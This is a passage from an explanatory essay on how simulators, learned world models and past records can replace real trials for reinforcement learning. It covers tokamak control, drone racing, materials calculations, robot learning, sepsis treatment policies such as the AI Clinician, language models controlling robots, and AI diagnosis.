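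Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their controllers avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate some kinds of disruption, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic safety system.

### A drone against three champions

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Swift that flew using only its own sensors and computer. Its policy trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

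Kaufmann and colleagues then made three flights with the policy on the real track, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings showed how the drone's own estimate of its position went wrong at speed, and how the real forces on it differed from the simulated ones. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. A second round of correction changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

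Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week, and it won most of its races against each of them. Its best race was half a second faster than any human's. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested in simulation how much the correction mattered. They compared Swift with three other methods: a learned policy without any correction, one trained with randomised simulators, and a conventional planner that followed a precomputed fastest path. All of them finished the course in an idealised simulator. When the simulator included realistic airflow or sensor errors, none of the three completed a lap.

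Swift relied on more than fifty seconds of real data, because Kaufmann and colleagues had also fitted their model of the air forces to flights on the same track. But each trial was cheap, since a crash at worst destroyed a drone that weighed less than a kilogram.

### What has happened since

Later work has shown that both results can be repeated, and has made it clearer which errors simulators miss. The next big drone result came in April 2025 at a race in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers supplied the drones, banned motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. It used one camera and motion sensors, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 100 kilometres an hour.

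Without motion capture, the Delft team could not correct its simulator as Swift's designers had, so it instead randomised the simulated drone's properties, varying most of them by 40% or 50%. In the fastest lap, the real forces sometimes differed by more than 30% from the standard model's values, but the drone still finished. The policy that flew that lap was trained with some properties varying by only 15% or 20%. The most reliable policy was trained with wider ranges, flew more slowly and succeeded in about 38 of its 43 real flights.

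Bahnam and colleagues' simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, because it left out the errors the drone made when estimating its position from camera images. A crash could also knock the camera out of alignment. After a crash or repair, the team made one flight around the track with one of its safer policies and used the images to work out the camera's new angle.

*On Your Own* (2025) shows the value of exact measurement. Its drone beat professional pilots in an arena where instruments recorded its true position, and was competitive with a champion in an arena without those instruments. The comparison is rough because the opponents differed.

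In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) repeated the TCV fusion result on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They trained each controller in under a day and reached their targets on the first real discharge (one run of the machine). To avoid disturbing other scientists, they let the controller take over near the end of discharges that had already served their main purpose. In an early test, stronger heating than in training pushed the plasma's edge much closer to the wall. For a second session they changed how the simulator treated temperature and pressure, and the error in the plasma's shape and position fell to about 1.5 centimetres or less.

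Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller in more than ten discharges on a Chinese company's machine. In seven representative discharges, it typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target height, about as well as the existing controller and with less effort from the coils. Losing control of the plasma's height puts heavy loads on the machine and can threaten its structure. In one recent series of 251 discharges there, 95 ended in disruption, and uncontrolled vertical movement of the plasma caused 77% of those.

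The hardest part of a discharge to simulate is its end, when operators reduce the current and the plasma comes close to several kinds of instability. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, therefore combined known physics with a neural network trained on records of 311 earlier discharges, only five of them in the demanding conditions they cared about. The resulting model could simulate about 10,000 shutdowns a second on a single chip, and a learning algorithm used it to plan safer ones.

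Testing the plans took nine real discharges. Two were used to fix an old software fault. Another ended in disruption because a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the plasma much less stable than predicted. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the simulator and trained again. Similar errors occurred in later discharges without causing the same instability. On the last day, all four discharges shut down successfully, including two with 20% more current than before, a level for which nobody had any shutdown records.

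Simulators do not yet match the real machine in every case. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controls how fast different layers of the plasma rotate. The policy followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the real machine, where steady errors remained. The simulator had no delays and used smooth measurements, while the real ones were noisy.

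| Work | Task | Real trials used | What a failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | Plasma shape, TCV | No tuning on the machine, but ranges and starting points from earlier experiments | A lost plasma |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Drone race | Three correction flights, about 50 seconds | A broken drone |
| Subbotin and colleagues | Plasma shape, DIII-D | No tuning before the first test, then a revised simulator | The tail end of a discharge |
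| Wang and colleagues | Plasma shutdown, TCV | 311 recorded discharges and nine new ones | A disruption |
| Bahnam and colleagues | Drone race | Repeated test flights, 43 with the most reliable policy | A repair and a calibration flight |
| Xing and colleagues | Plasma height, EXL-50U | More than ten test discharges | A disruption that could damage the machine |

These numbers are tiny next to AlphaZero's 44 million games. Most of the practice now happens in simulation, which can cover situations that operators would never have time to try. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller for the start of a discharge on 1,024 targets, entirely in simulation. The controller brought the plasma into the intended configuration for 86% of the targets, but for only 59% of those with the highest currents, some of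 which may be physically impossible to reach. The same test on a real tokamak would take four times as many discharges as the EXL-50U series.

### When the equation is known but too hard to solve

Computers can quickly solve good approximate equations for drones and tokamaks, but not for some problems in materials science. One example is calculating a semiconductor's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. In principle, physicists can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which they have known since 1926.

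The calculation is difficult because every electron affects every other, so it has to follow all of them at once. If a computer represents space with ten points in each direction, one electron has 10³ possible positions and *N* electrons have 10³ᴺ combinations. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so describing it takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

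Physicists therefore solve easier equations. A common shortcut, density functional theory, replaces the separate electrons with their overall density and approximates how they affect each other. Its simplest version is the local density approximation, or LDA. A more accurate method, GW, describes the interaction in more detail. If the number of electrons grows tenfold, an LDA calculation takes about 1,000 times as long and a GW calculation about 10,000 times as long. Suppose that for 100 electrons, a supercomputer needs one minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW.

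| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer 1,000 times faster would cut the last figure to 19 years, but with GW it could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

The extra time does improve accuracy. LDA often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. When Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues tested a full version of GW in 2006, it came much closer but was still off by about 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals, and 11% for zinc oxide. An engineer who needed the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1% would have had to make the material and measure it. Even an exact solution would describe only a perfect crystal, while a real sample contains impurities that have to be measured.

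Many machine learning programs now learn from the results of density functional calculations and reproduce them in a tiny fraction of the time. This makes it practical to simulate large systems, but the programs also copy the errors in their training data. A more ambitious approach is to learn a better approximation for the density functional calculations themselves. DeepMind did this in 2021 with a network called DM21, and Microsoft in 2025 with one called Skala. Both learned mostly from very accurate calculations on small molecules, which are feasible because small molecules have few electrons. Nobody has proved how accurate a fast approximation can be, so how far this approach can go is an open question.

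AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best reason for optimism. Simulating how a protein folds also takes an enormous amount of computation, and AlphaFold avoided doing so by learning from known shapes. But laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring those shapes, so AlphaFold replaced future trials by using the results of a very large number of past ones. It also benefits from comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, which a newly invented material does not have.

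An inaccurate simulator can still replace most laboratory trials. Suppose a company wants a new solar-cell material and has 10,000 candidates. A quick calculation discards the worst 90%, a slower one discards 90% of the rest, and a final one leaves ten to make in the laboratory. If each calculation wrongly discards 30% of the good candidates that reach it, about a third of the good ones survive all three, which may be enough if the company needs only one.

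An AI that designs things can also partly choose its problems. It can prefer materials that existing methods predict well, just as Degrave and colleagues kept their policy out of regions their simulator got wrong. But the best material may be hard to simulate. An AI that relied on simulation alone would miss it however long it searched, while one that could also run experiments would find it, but more slowly.

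### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton objects to simulation more generally. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning and wrote with Silver about learning from experience. According to The Next Web, he told a podcast in 2026 that the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is "microscopic". His objection rests on his "big world hypothesis", that reality is always larger than an agent's model of it. He added that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds, and that somebody has to decide what to simulate, which puts human judgement back into the learning process. He favours learning from real experience, as some robots already do.

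The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but a simulator can still work because it needs to include only what affects the task. TCV's simulator left out nearly everything about the world, including how heat moves through the plasma, and the controller still worked the first time.

Sutton's point about human judgement is stronger, because engineers often learn what affects the task from a failure. Wang and colleagues added errors in the gap at the inner wall only after a real disruption, and the Delft simulator had no errors in reading camera images. More simulated practice would not have revealed either omission. What a simulator leaves out limits a learner confined to it. A few real trials can raise that limit, so the need for them mostly just slows a learner that is allowed some.

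People are much harder to simulate than magnets. A self-driving car trained among simulated drivers who always give way would learn to push into traffic, and no equation predicts which real drivers will brake. Sutton's objection is therefore much weaker for a racing drone alone on a track than for a car in a city. Even Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent.

### When a simulator is enough

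A simulator can replace nearly all real trials if researchers know the relevant equations and a computer can solve them fast enough for millions of practice runs. Magnetic control of a plasma meets these conditions. Plasma shutdown did not, so Wang and colleagues needed data from hundreds of past discharges to fill in the missing physics. Finding the band gap of an unfamiliar material may require a laboratory.

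The remaining unknowns should also be few enough to list, with ranges that engineers can estimate from measurements. Randomisation can handle a motor that is 30% weaker than expected, but not a problem nobody thought of. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes, because it assumes the track looks as it did in training.

A rough simulator can stand in for the real machine only if the machine can detect its own errors and correct them before they grow. It can be enough for a controller that acts 10,000 times a second. A bridge designer needs a more accurate one, because nobody can adjust the thickness of the steel after the bridge opens.

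Finally, the first real trial must be one whose failure people can tolerate. This was true of a small drone and a research tokamak, but it will be less true of fusion power stations. Wang and colleagues describe the risk from disruptions as intolerable at high current and high stored energy, and they expect operators of the next large tokamaks to raise performance gradually. In steps of 20%, doubling the current would take four steps. At the Joint European Torus in England, raising the current by only about 15% in one type of discharge increased the share that ended in disruption from about 20% to about 50%.

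## Learning from past records and from very few trials

Nobody has equations that predict how a patient with sepsis will respond to a drug, and simulators of robot hands are least accurate when the hand squeezes something soft. AI systems in such fields need real trials, but they can get by with fewer new ones if they learn more from each or learn from trials that other people have already run.

### Practice inside a learned model

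A program that has no simulator can build a world model, as Silver and Sutton want their agents to do. It acts in the real environment for a while, and a neural network learns from the results to predict the next observation and reward from the current observation and action. The program then practises against these predictions, which takes only computing time, before it returns to the real environment for more data. Researchers call this practising in imagination. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), for example, uses real interaction only to build the model, and all the policy's trial and error happens inside it.

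Researchers have mostly measured progress on Atari video games. DeepMind's DQN, which learned dozens of them from the screen image in the mid-2010s, used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of non-stop play. People can learn to play acceptably within minutes, as *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) points out. A later test, Atari 100k, therefore allows a program only 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, or roughly two hours of play per game according to *Optimistic World Models* (2026).

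*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the breakthrough on this test. It works much like AlphaZero, except that it learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score, EfficientZero had an average of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 over the 26 games. DQN had an average of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 with 500 times as much data. Both averages overstate typical performance because a few very high scores pull them up. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games.

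Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, follows the imagination recipe more literally. Its third version was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) extends the method to a single model that covers all 26 Atari games and scores 110% of the human level, where earlier programs trained a separate model for each game. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new best result among programs that break the screen image into discrete pieces.

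These programs replace play with computation. DIAMOND, for example, needs about 150 hours on one graphics card to learn from two hours of a single game. The learned models are also less useful than the scores suggest. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), researchers froze the finished world models from several strong programs, trained new policies inside them and tested those policies in the real games. They conclude that a weak model can produce a strong player. This makes sense because during ordinary training the program keeps returning to the real game, which corrects the model in the situations the current policy reaches. A new policy reaches other situations, where the model has not been corrected.

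### A skill in an afternoon

In 2022 Philipp Wu, Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer on a real four-legged robot without a simulator. In about an hour, the robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. Robot arms have since learned more useful skills in about the same time, usually with help from a person.

The strongest earlier method, HIL-SERL, lets a person take over the robot arm during training to correct it. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares it with a newer method on three real-world tasks, with objects in widely varying positions. After 160 minutes of training, the newer method succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for HIL-SERL, and it needed fewer corrections. Its success rate was 90% at picking up and placing a banana, but 55% at a task with a pot.

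For *World4RL* (2025), researchers recorded 150 real attempts at each of six tasks: 50 by a person, 50 by a partly trained policy and 50 by a policy that moved at random. The robot then practised only inside a world model built from these recordings. It succeeded in 93.3% of real tests, although the objects and the arm started from the same positions every time. Building the model took 20 hours on four processors, and practising one task took about six hours on one processor.

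Most real jobs require a success rate above 93%. *RL-100* (2025) starts from a policy that already works about 90% of the time, does most of the further learning offline, and then uses a small number of real attempts to raise the success rate towards 99% or more. It describes letting an untrained policy explore on real hardware as risky and wasteful.

Small tests make very high success rates hard to confirm. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots reached 100% success on four tasks when a person guided their exploration or supplied demonstrations, but each figure comes from only ten test runs. A robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Confirming a success rate above 99% requires about 300 runs without a failure, which can take longer than the training did. The researchers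 also found that adding robots cut the number of practice attempts each robot needed, so a laboratory can shorten training somewhat by buying more robots.

### If the robot could not try again

Each of these learners could fail without serious consequences. A program can lose hundreds of lives in two hours of Atari games, and someone can put a dropped banana back on the table.

Better sample efficiency reduces the danger when failures are permanent, because each attempt is a risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a learner that needs 1,000 attempts has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing its training. A learner that needs only 50 has a 60% chance, which is much better but still far too low for a surgical robot.

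A world model doesn't remove the problem, because it predicts disasters badly if its data contain none. A model trained only on recordings of careful driving has no examples of skids. It may predict that a car can take an icy corner at any speed, and a policy that practises in it will then learn to do so. This is the same problem as simulator errors, except that nobody has checked this simulator against physics. The 50 random attempts per task in *World4RL* gave the model examples of what bad actions lead to. Researchers can collect such attempts with a robot arm at a table, but not with a car on a motorway.

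The human corrections matter because they play the role of the mentor in learning theory, who steps in before the learner does something it can't undo. The method therefore carries over to dangerous tasks where a supervisor can see trouble coming and has time to act. For example, a senior surgeon can take the instrument from a trainee, but can't take back a drug that is already in the patient's blood.

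### Why rare actions look too good

Offline learning means learning a policy from existing records without taking new actions. It puts nobody at risk, and hospitals already have millions of records. The difficulty is that a learner searching records for the best action tends to pick one that people seldom took.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case from the records of a Boston hospital. For one type of intensive-care patient, doctors usually gave almost no fluid and no drug to raise blood pressure. Of the 161 patients treated this way, 148 (92%) survived. All six patients who received a much more aggressive treatment survived. A program that only compares the averages will recommend the aggressive treatment.

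But if that treatment were exactly as good as the usual one, the chance that all six patients survive would still be 60%. If it were much worse, with a survival rate of 75%, the chance would be 18%. A program also compares many treatments at once. If five rare treatments were each tried on six patients, and all were just as good as the usual one, the chance that at least one would have no deaths is 99%.

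If a program wrongly learned that a treatment guarantees survival, it would soon find its mistake if it could try the treatment again and see some patients die. An offline learner, which has only past records, keeps the error and spreads it to earlier decisions, because every decision that leads to the treatment looks good as well.

One remedy is pessimism, which scores each action by its lowest plausible success rate given the records. At 95% confidence, the true survival rate is above 61% if six of six patients survived, and above about 88% if 148 of 161 did, so a pessimistic program chooses the usual treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies this idea to simulated robots and then to sepsis records. The researchers could test the robots by running them, but for sepsis they had to rely on indirect measures, such as how often the program agreed with the doctors.

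Pessimism doesn't help when the records mislead for a reason other than having too few cases. Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients die most often, so aggressive treatment can look harmful. When Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained programs on sepsis records, the programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing patients who were equally ill, but they can judge how ill patients were only from the measurements the hospital recorded.

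The missing information includes what doctors were trying to achieve. Doctors reduce drugs that raise blood pressure when a patient improves, and they also stop them when the patient and family choose comfort over further treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that the usual records don't distinguish the two cases. Guidelines call for more of the drug as a patient in septic shock gets worse, but a program that learns from these records may learn to give less.

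### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn medical treatment from past records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such a program might reduce deaths from about 13% of patients to about 5%.

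According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program learned from 17,083 patients in intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. In each state the program could choose among 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The records showed how often each treatment led from one state to another, and whether the patient was alive 90 days later. The program used these frequencies to calculate the policy with the best chance of survival, as the pump operator could with known probabilities.

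Nobody had treated a patient by this policy, so the researchers had to estimate from the records how well it would work. The standard method is importance sampling. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done, and it gives each patient a weight:

*w* = product over all steps of (probability that the program picks the action taken) / (probability that the doctors pick it)

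The AI Clinician always picks the same treatment in a given state, so a single disagreement with the doctor makes the product zero and removes the patient from the estimate. If a stay has 15 steps and doctors choose the program's treatment half the time at each, the chance that a record matches at every step is (1/2)¹⁵, or one in 32,768. The table shows how many of 17,083 records remain at various levels of agreement.

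| Agreement at each step | Share of records that match at all 15 steps | Matching records out of 17,083 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 32,768 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1 in 211 | 81 |
| 80% | 1 in 28 | 600 |
| 90% | 1 in 5 | 3,500 |

At 50% agreement, there is probably no match. If there is one, its weight is 2¹⁵ = 32,768. With a score of +100 for survival and −100 for death, one matching survivor gives the policy an estimated value of 32,768 × 100 / 17,083 = 192, although the highest possible value is 100. If that patient died, the estimate is −192. Researchers usually divide by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but leaves it just as dependent on one patient.

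Real stays vary in length, and agreement is more common in easy cases, so the true numbers are a little better. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar program on the same database and tested it on 3,855 patients it had not learned from. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and those patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for everyone. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. A policy of never giving either treatment seemed to outperform everything else, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither.

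A second way to evaluate a policy is to run it on simulated patients, using the transition frequencies from the records. The resulting estimates are stable but optimistic. On the scale used by Gottesman and colleagues, the doctors' real results were worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. Their simulated estimate for the program was about 70, which would mean that nobody died and patients left intensive care in less than half the usual time. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which builds a more modern simulator of sepsis patients, concludes that neither evaluation method is sufficient alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either.

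Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in a second, independent set of hospital records, deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the program would have recommended. This is weak evidence that the recommendations were good, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in graphs for their own program, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest doses, so the graphs mainly show that patients on very high doses are very ill.

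### What the critics found, and the reply

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked at individual patients. One was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery, who went home on the fifth day. Doctors usually gave patients in her state 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open. The program recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, based on the six survivors described above. She already had signs of fluid on the lungs, and the extra fluid would probably have made this worse.

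Her case was one of many. In the 100 states where the program's choice was rarest, doctors had made that choice 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. Those states covered about a quarter of all the treatment decisions in the data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended one in 87 of them. More than half of the simulated patients who left intensive care alive did so while still on vasopressors, compared with 5% of real patients. Ji and colleagues trace this partly to the four-hour blocks and partly to the end of the recording window being counted as a discharge.

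In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues had already answered an earlier group of critics. They wrote that the program was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to dose patients. They said they had removed rare decisions, and that in 513 of the 750 patient states more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the program's. They had also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Of these, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of real patients, and the average length of stay also matched closely.

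The reply is right about the program's purpose but less convincing about the evidence. Agreement of 5% is a low threshold for evaluation, because at that level only one record in 400 matches over two steps. A treatment counted as rare only if it had fewer than five cases in a state, so the one with six survivors was not excluded. Averages can also match when the details differ. Ji and colleagues found that the average length of stay had concealed far too many very short stays among the simulated patients.

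The program's advice has since been tested in more realistic settings, but not yet in the care of real patients. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician against four kinds of dangerous decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and a recommendation screen. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier test, in which off-duty doctors reviewed the advice for batches of recorded patients, and a planned one, in which the program would run beside real patients in four British intensive-care units. The planned test would enrol 64 participants and check only whether the system works in practice, ahead of a large randomised trial. It is still listed as "not yet enrolling".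 A copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, shows no update since February 2023, although the test was due to end that June.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, which used a newer program. In an evaluation on 6,928 recorded patients, the program outperformed the doctors, but its advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organs. The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six written complex cases each, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw the program's recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have chosen an optimal treatment 32%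 of the time if they had always followed the program. A program that looked better than doctors on past records was therefore worse than them on the cases where they most wanted help, and the physicians who saw its advice did well mainly by changing it.

### How far records can take a learner

A randomised trial avoids the matching problem, because the doctors in one group follow the program from the start and the trial can use every patient's outcome. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 22.5% to 20%, a trial would need about 8,400 patients, half the number of records the AI Clinician learned from. Unlike those records, the trial would show whether following the program reduces deaths.

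Offline learning is hard to evaluate, and it is also limited because records contain no evidence about a treatment that nobody has tried. It can still improve on average practice. If one doctor handles the first day of sepsis best and another the third, a program can combine their approaches and outperform both. Gottesman and colleagues describe the realistic aim as helping clinicians copy the best doctors at their best moments. In a later comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), they suggest using records to refine existing treatments rather than discover new ones. Refinement can save many lives in a disease where doctors disagree this much.

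### From text and video to a robot's hands

Prior data can come from other tasks. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, images and video, very little of which shows how to move a robot's joints. If that general knowledge carried over, a robot might need only a few attempts at a new task. Narayanan listed such transfer among the things that would count against his speed limit.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, making a winning chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms,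 lighting and layouts.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode with the piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart. Those three of the ten tasks accounted for about half its successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

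None of the older methods above comes close to learning from only five practice episodes. The result is good evidence that general training can replace much of the practice a robot would otherwise need, at least for tasks in which the hard part is knowing what to do. A model trained on text about chess and arithmetic can already produce the winning move and the sum. The dishwasher and laundry tasks depend much more on grip and contact, which people seldom describe in words. This partly supports Reed's argument that for most tasks the right records don't exist.

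Success with a simulated body leaves several questions open. A plate dropped in simulation does no real damage. Cloth and liquids are among the hardest things to simulate, so success or failure with them may not carry over to a real laundry room. The companies also don't publish everything they train on, so some of the skill may come from practice in robot simulators rather than from text and video.

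How well a model controls a robot also depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic found in its own tests that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly and do much better when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. It concluded in 2026 that leading models could not control a humanoid without such a controller. Some of what looks like transfer from text therefore comes from the controller, which learned to walk over millions of simulated steps, while the model directs where it goes.

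Tests on real robots have answered part of the objection about simulation. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots through 16 tasks, 30 times each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done in 143 earlier attempts. The same model could not load simulated laundry, so the simulator seems to be a poor guide to cloth in particular. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth version was very good.

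General language models now rank first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

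The specialised systems learn from demonstrations, which have taught robots more than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. He had assumed that robots would need a sense of touch to spread peanut butter or put a key in a lock, but they learned both from video alone. Recording a few hundred demonstrations takes a few days, so for many household tasks the missing data that worried Reed may take little work to produce.

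Language models are too slow to take over some tasks. *Robot-Use Agents*, a paper by an MIT researcher, notes that these agents pause to think between commands and may be less reliable than established systems, which matters most where safety is at stake. A plasma controller that acts 10,000 times a second can't wait for a language model, but the model can write a program that runs without it, much as the models in Artificial Analysis's test kept code from their practice episodes.

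The need for reliability is harder to overcome. A robot that succeeds 41% of the time is useful for folding towels if someone is there to deal with the failures. Carrying a pan of boiling water requires a success rate so high that confirming it takes hundreds of attempts, most of which would be safer to make with cold water.

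## Medicine: laboratory speed and the wait for results in patients

Medical trials vary widely in speed and expense. A program that diagnoses old cases gets immediate feedback, and its mistakes hurt nobody. A laboratory can often test a new protein within weeks. To show that a drug prevents broken bones, however, researchers need thousands of people and several years. AI can therefore practise far more in diagnosis and drug design than in treatment.

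### Diagnosis, where old cases come with answers

Most medical AI receives a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, then names a disease. MAI-DxO, which Microsoft researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, works step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a program called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas after each result.

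The researchers tested it on unusually puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published with their final diagnoses. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of these cases into a kind of game in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an early version of the study. A language model that has the whole case acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Each test has a price, so ordering everything is a poor strategy.

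EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO named the right disease in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases.

The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally call in specialists for patients this puzzling. A model may also have read some of the published cases during training. Private hospital records make a better test for that reason, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that used them. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model real past cases from the emergency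 department and graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to a ward. The model matched the doctors and often did better.

Diagnosis suits this kind of practice because any answer can be checked against a single old case. If the patient had lupus, "Lyme disease" is wrong, whatever the doctors thought at the time. By contrast, a treatment record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received, which is why so few records could be used to judge the AI Clinician. Choosing tests falls in between, because the record has no result for a test that nobody ordered. The gatekeeper has to invent one, so MAI-DxO's choice of tests can only be as good as the invented results.

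A program can learn from old cases only the diagnoses that somebody eventually made. The benchmark also does not measure whether patients would have lived longer or felt better. Microsoft plans to let patients at Beth Israel Deaconess talk to MAI-DxO while physicians independently assess the same patients, but it has not given a start date.

### Molecules that a laboratory can test quickly

Many modern drugs are proteins that attach to a particular protein in the body and block it or change what it does. Researchers call the attaching protein a binder and the other protein its target. Computers can now design binders from scratch, and researchers have to test far fewer of them in the laboratory than they once did.

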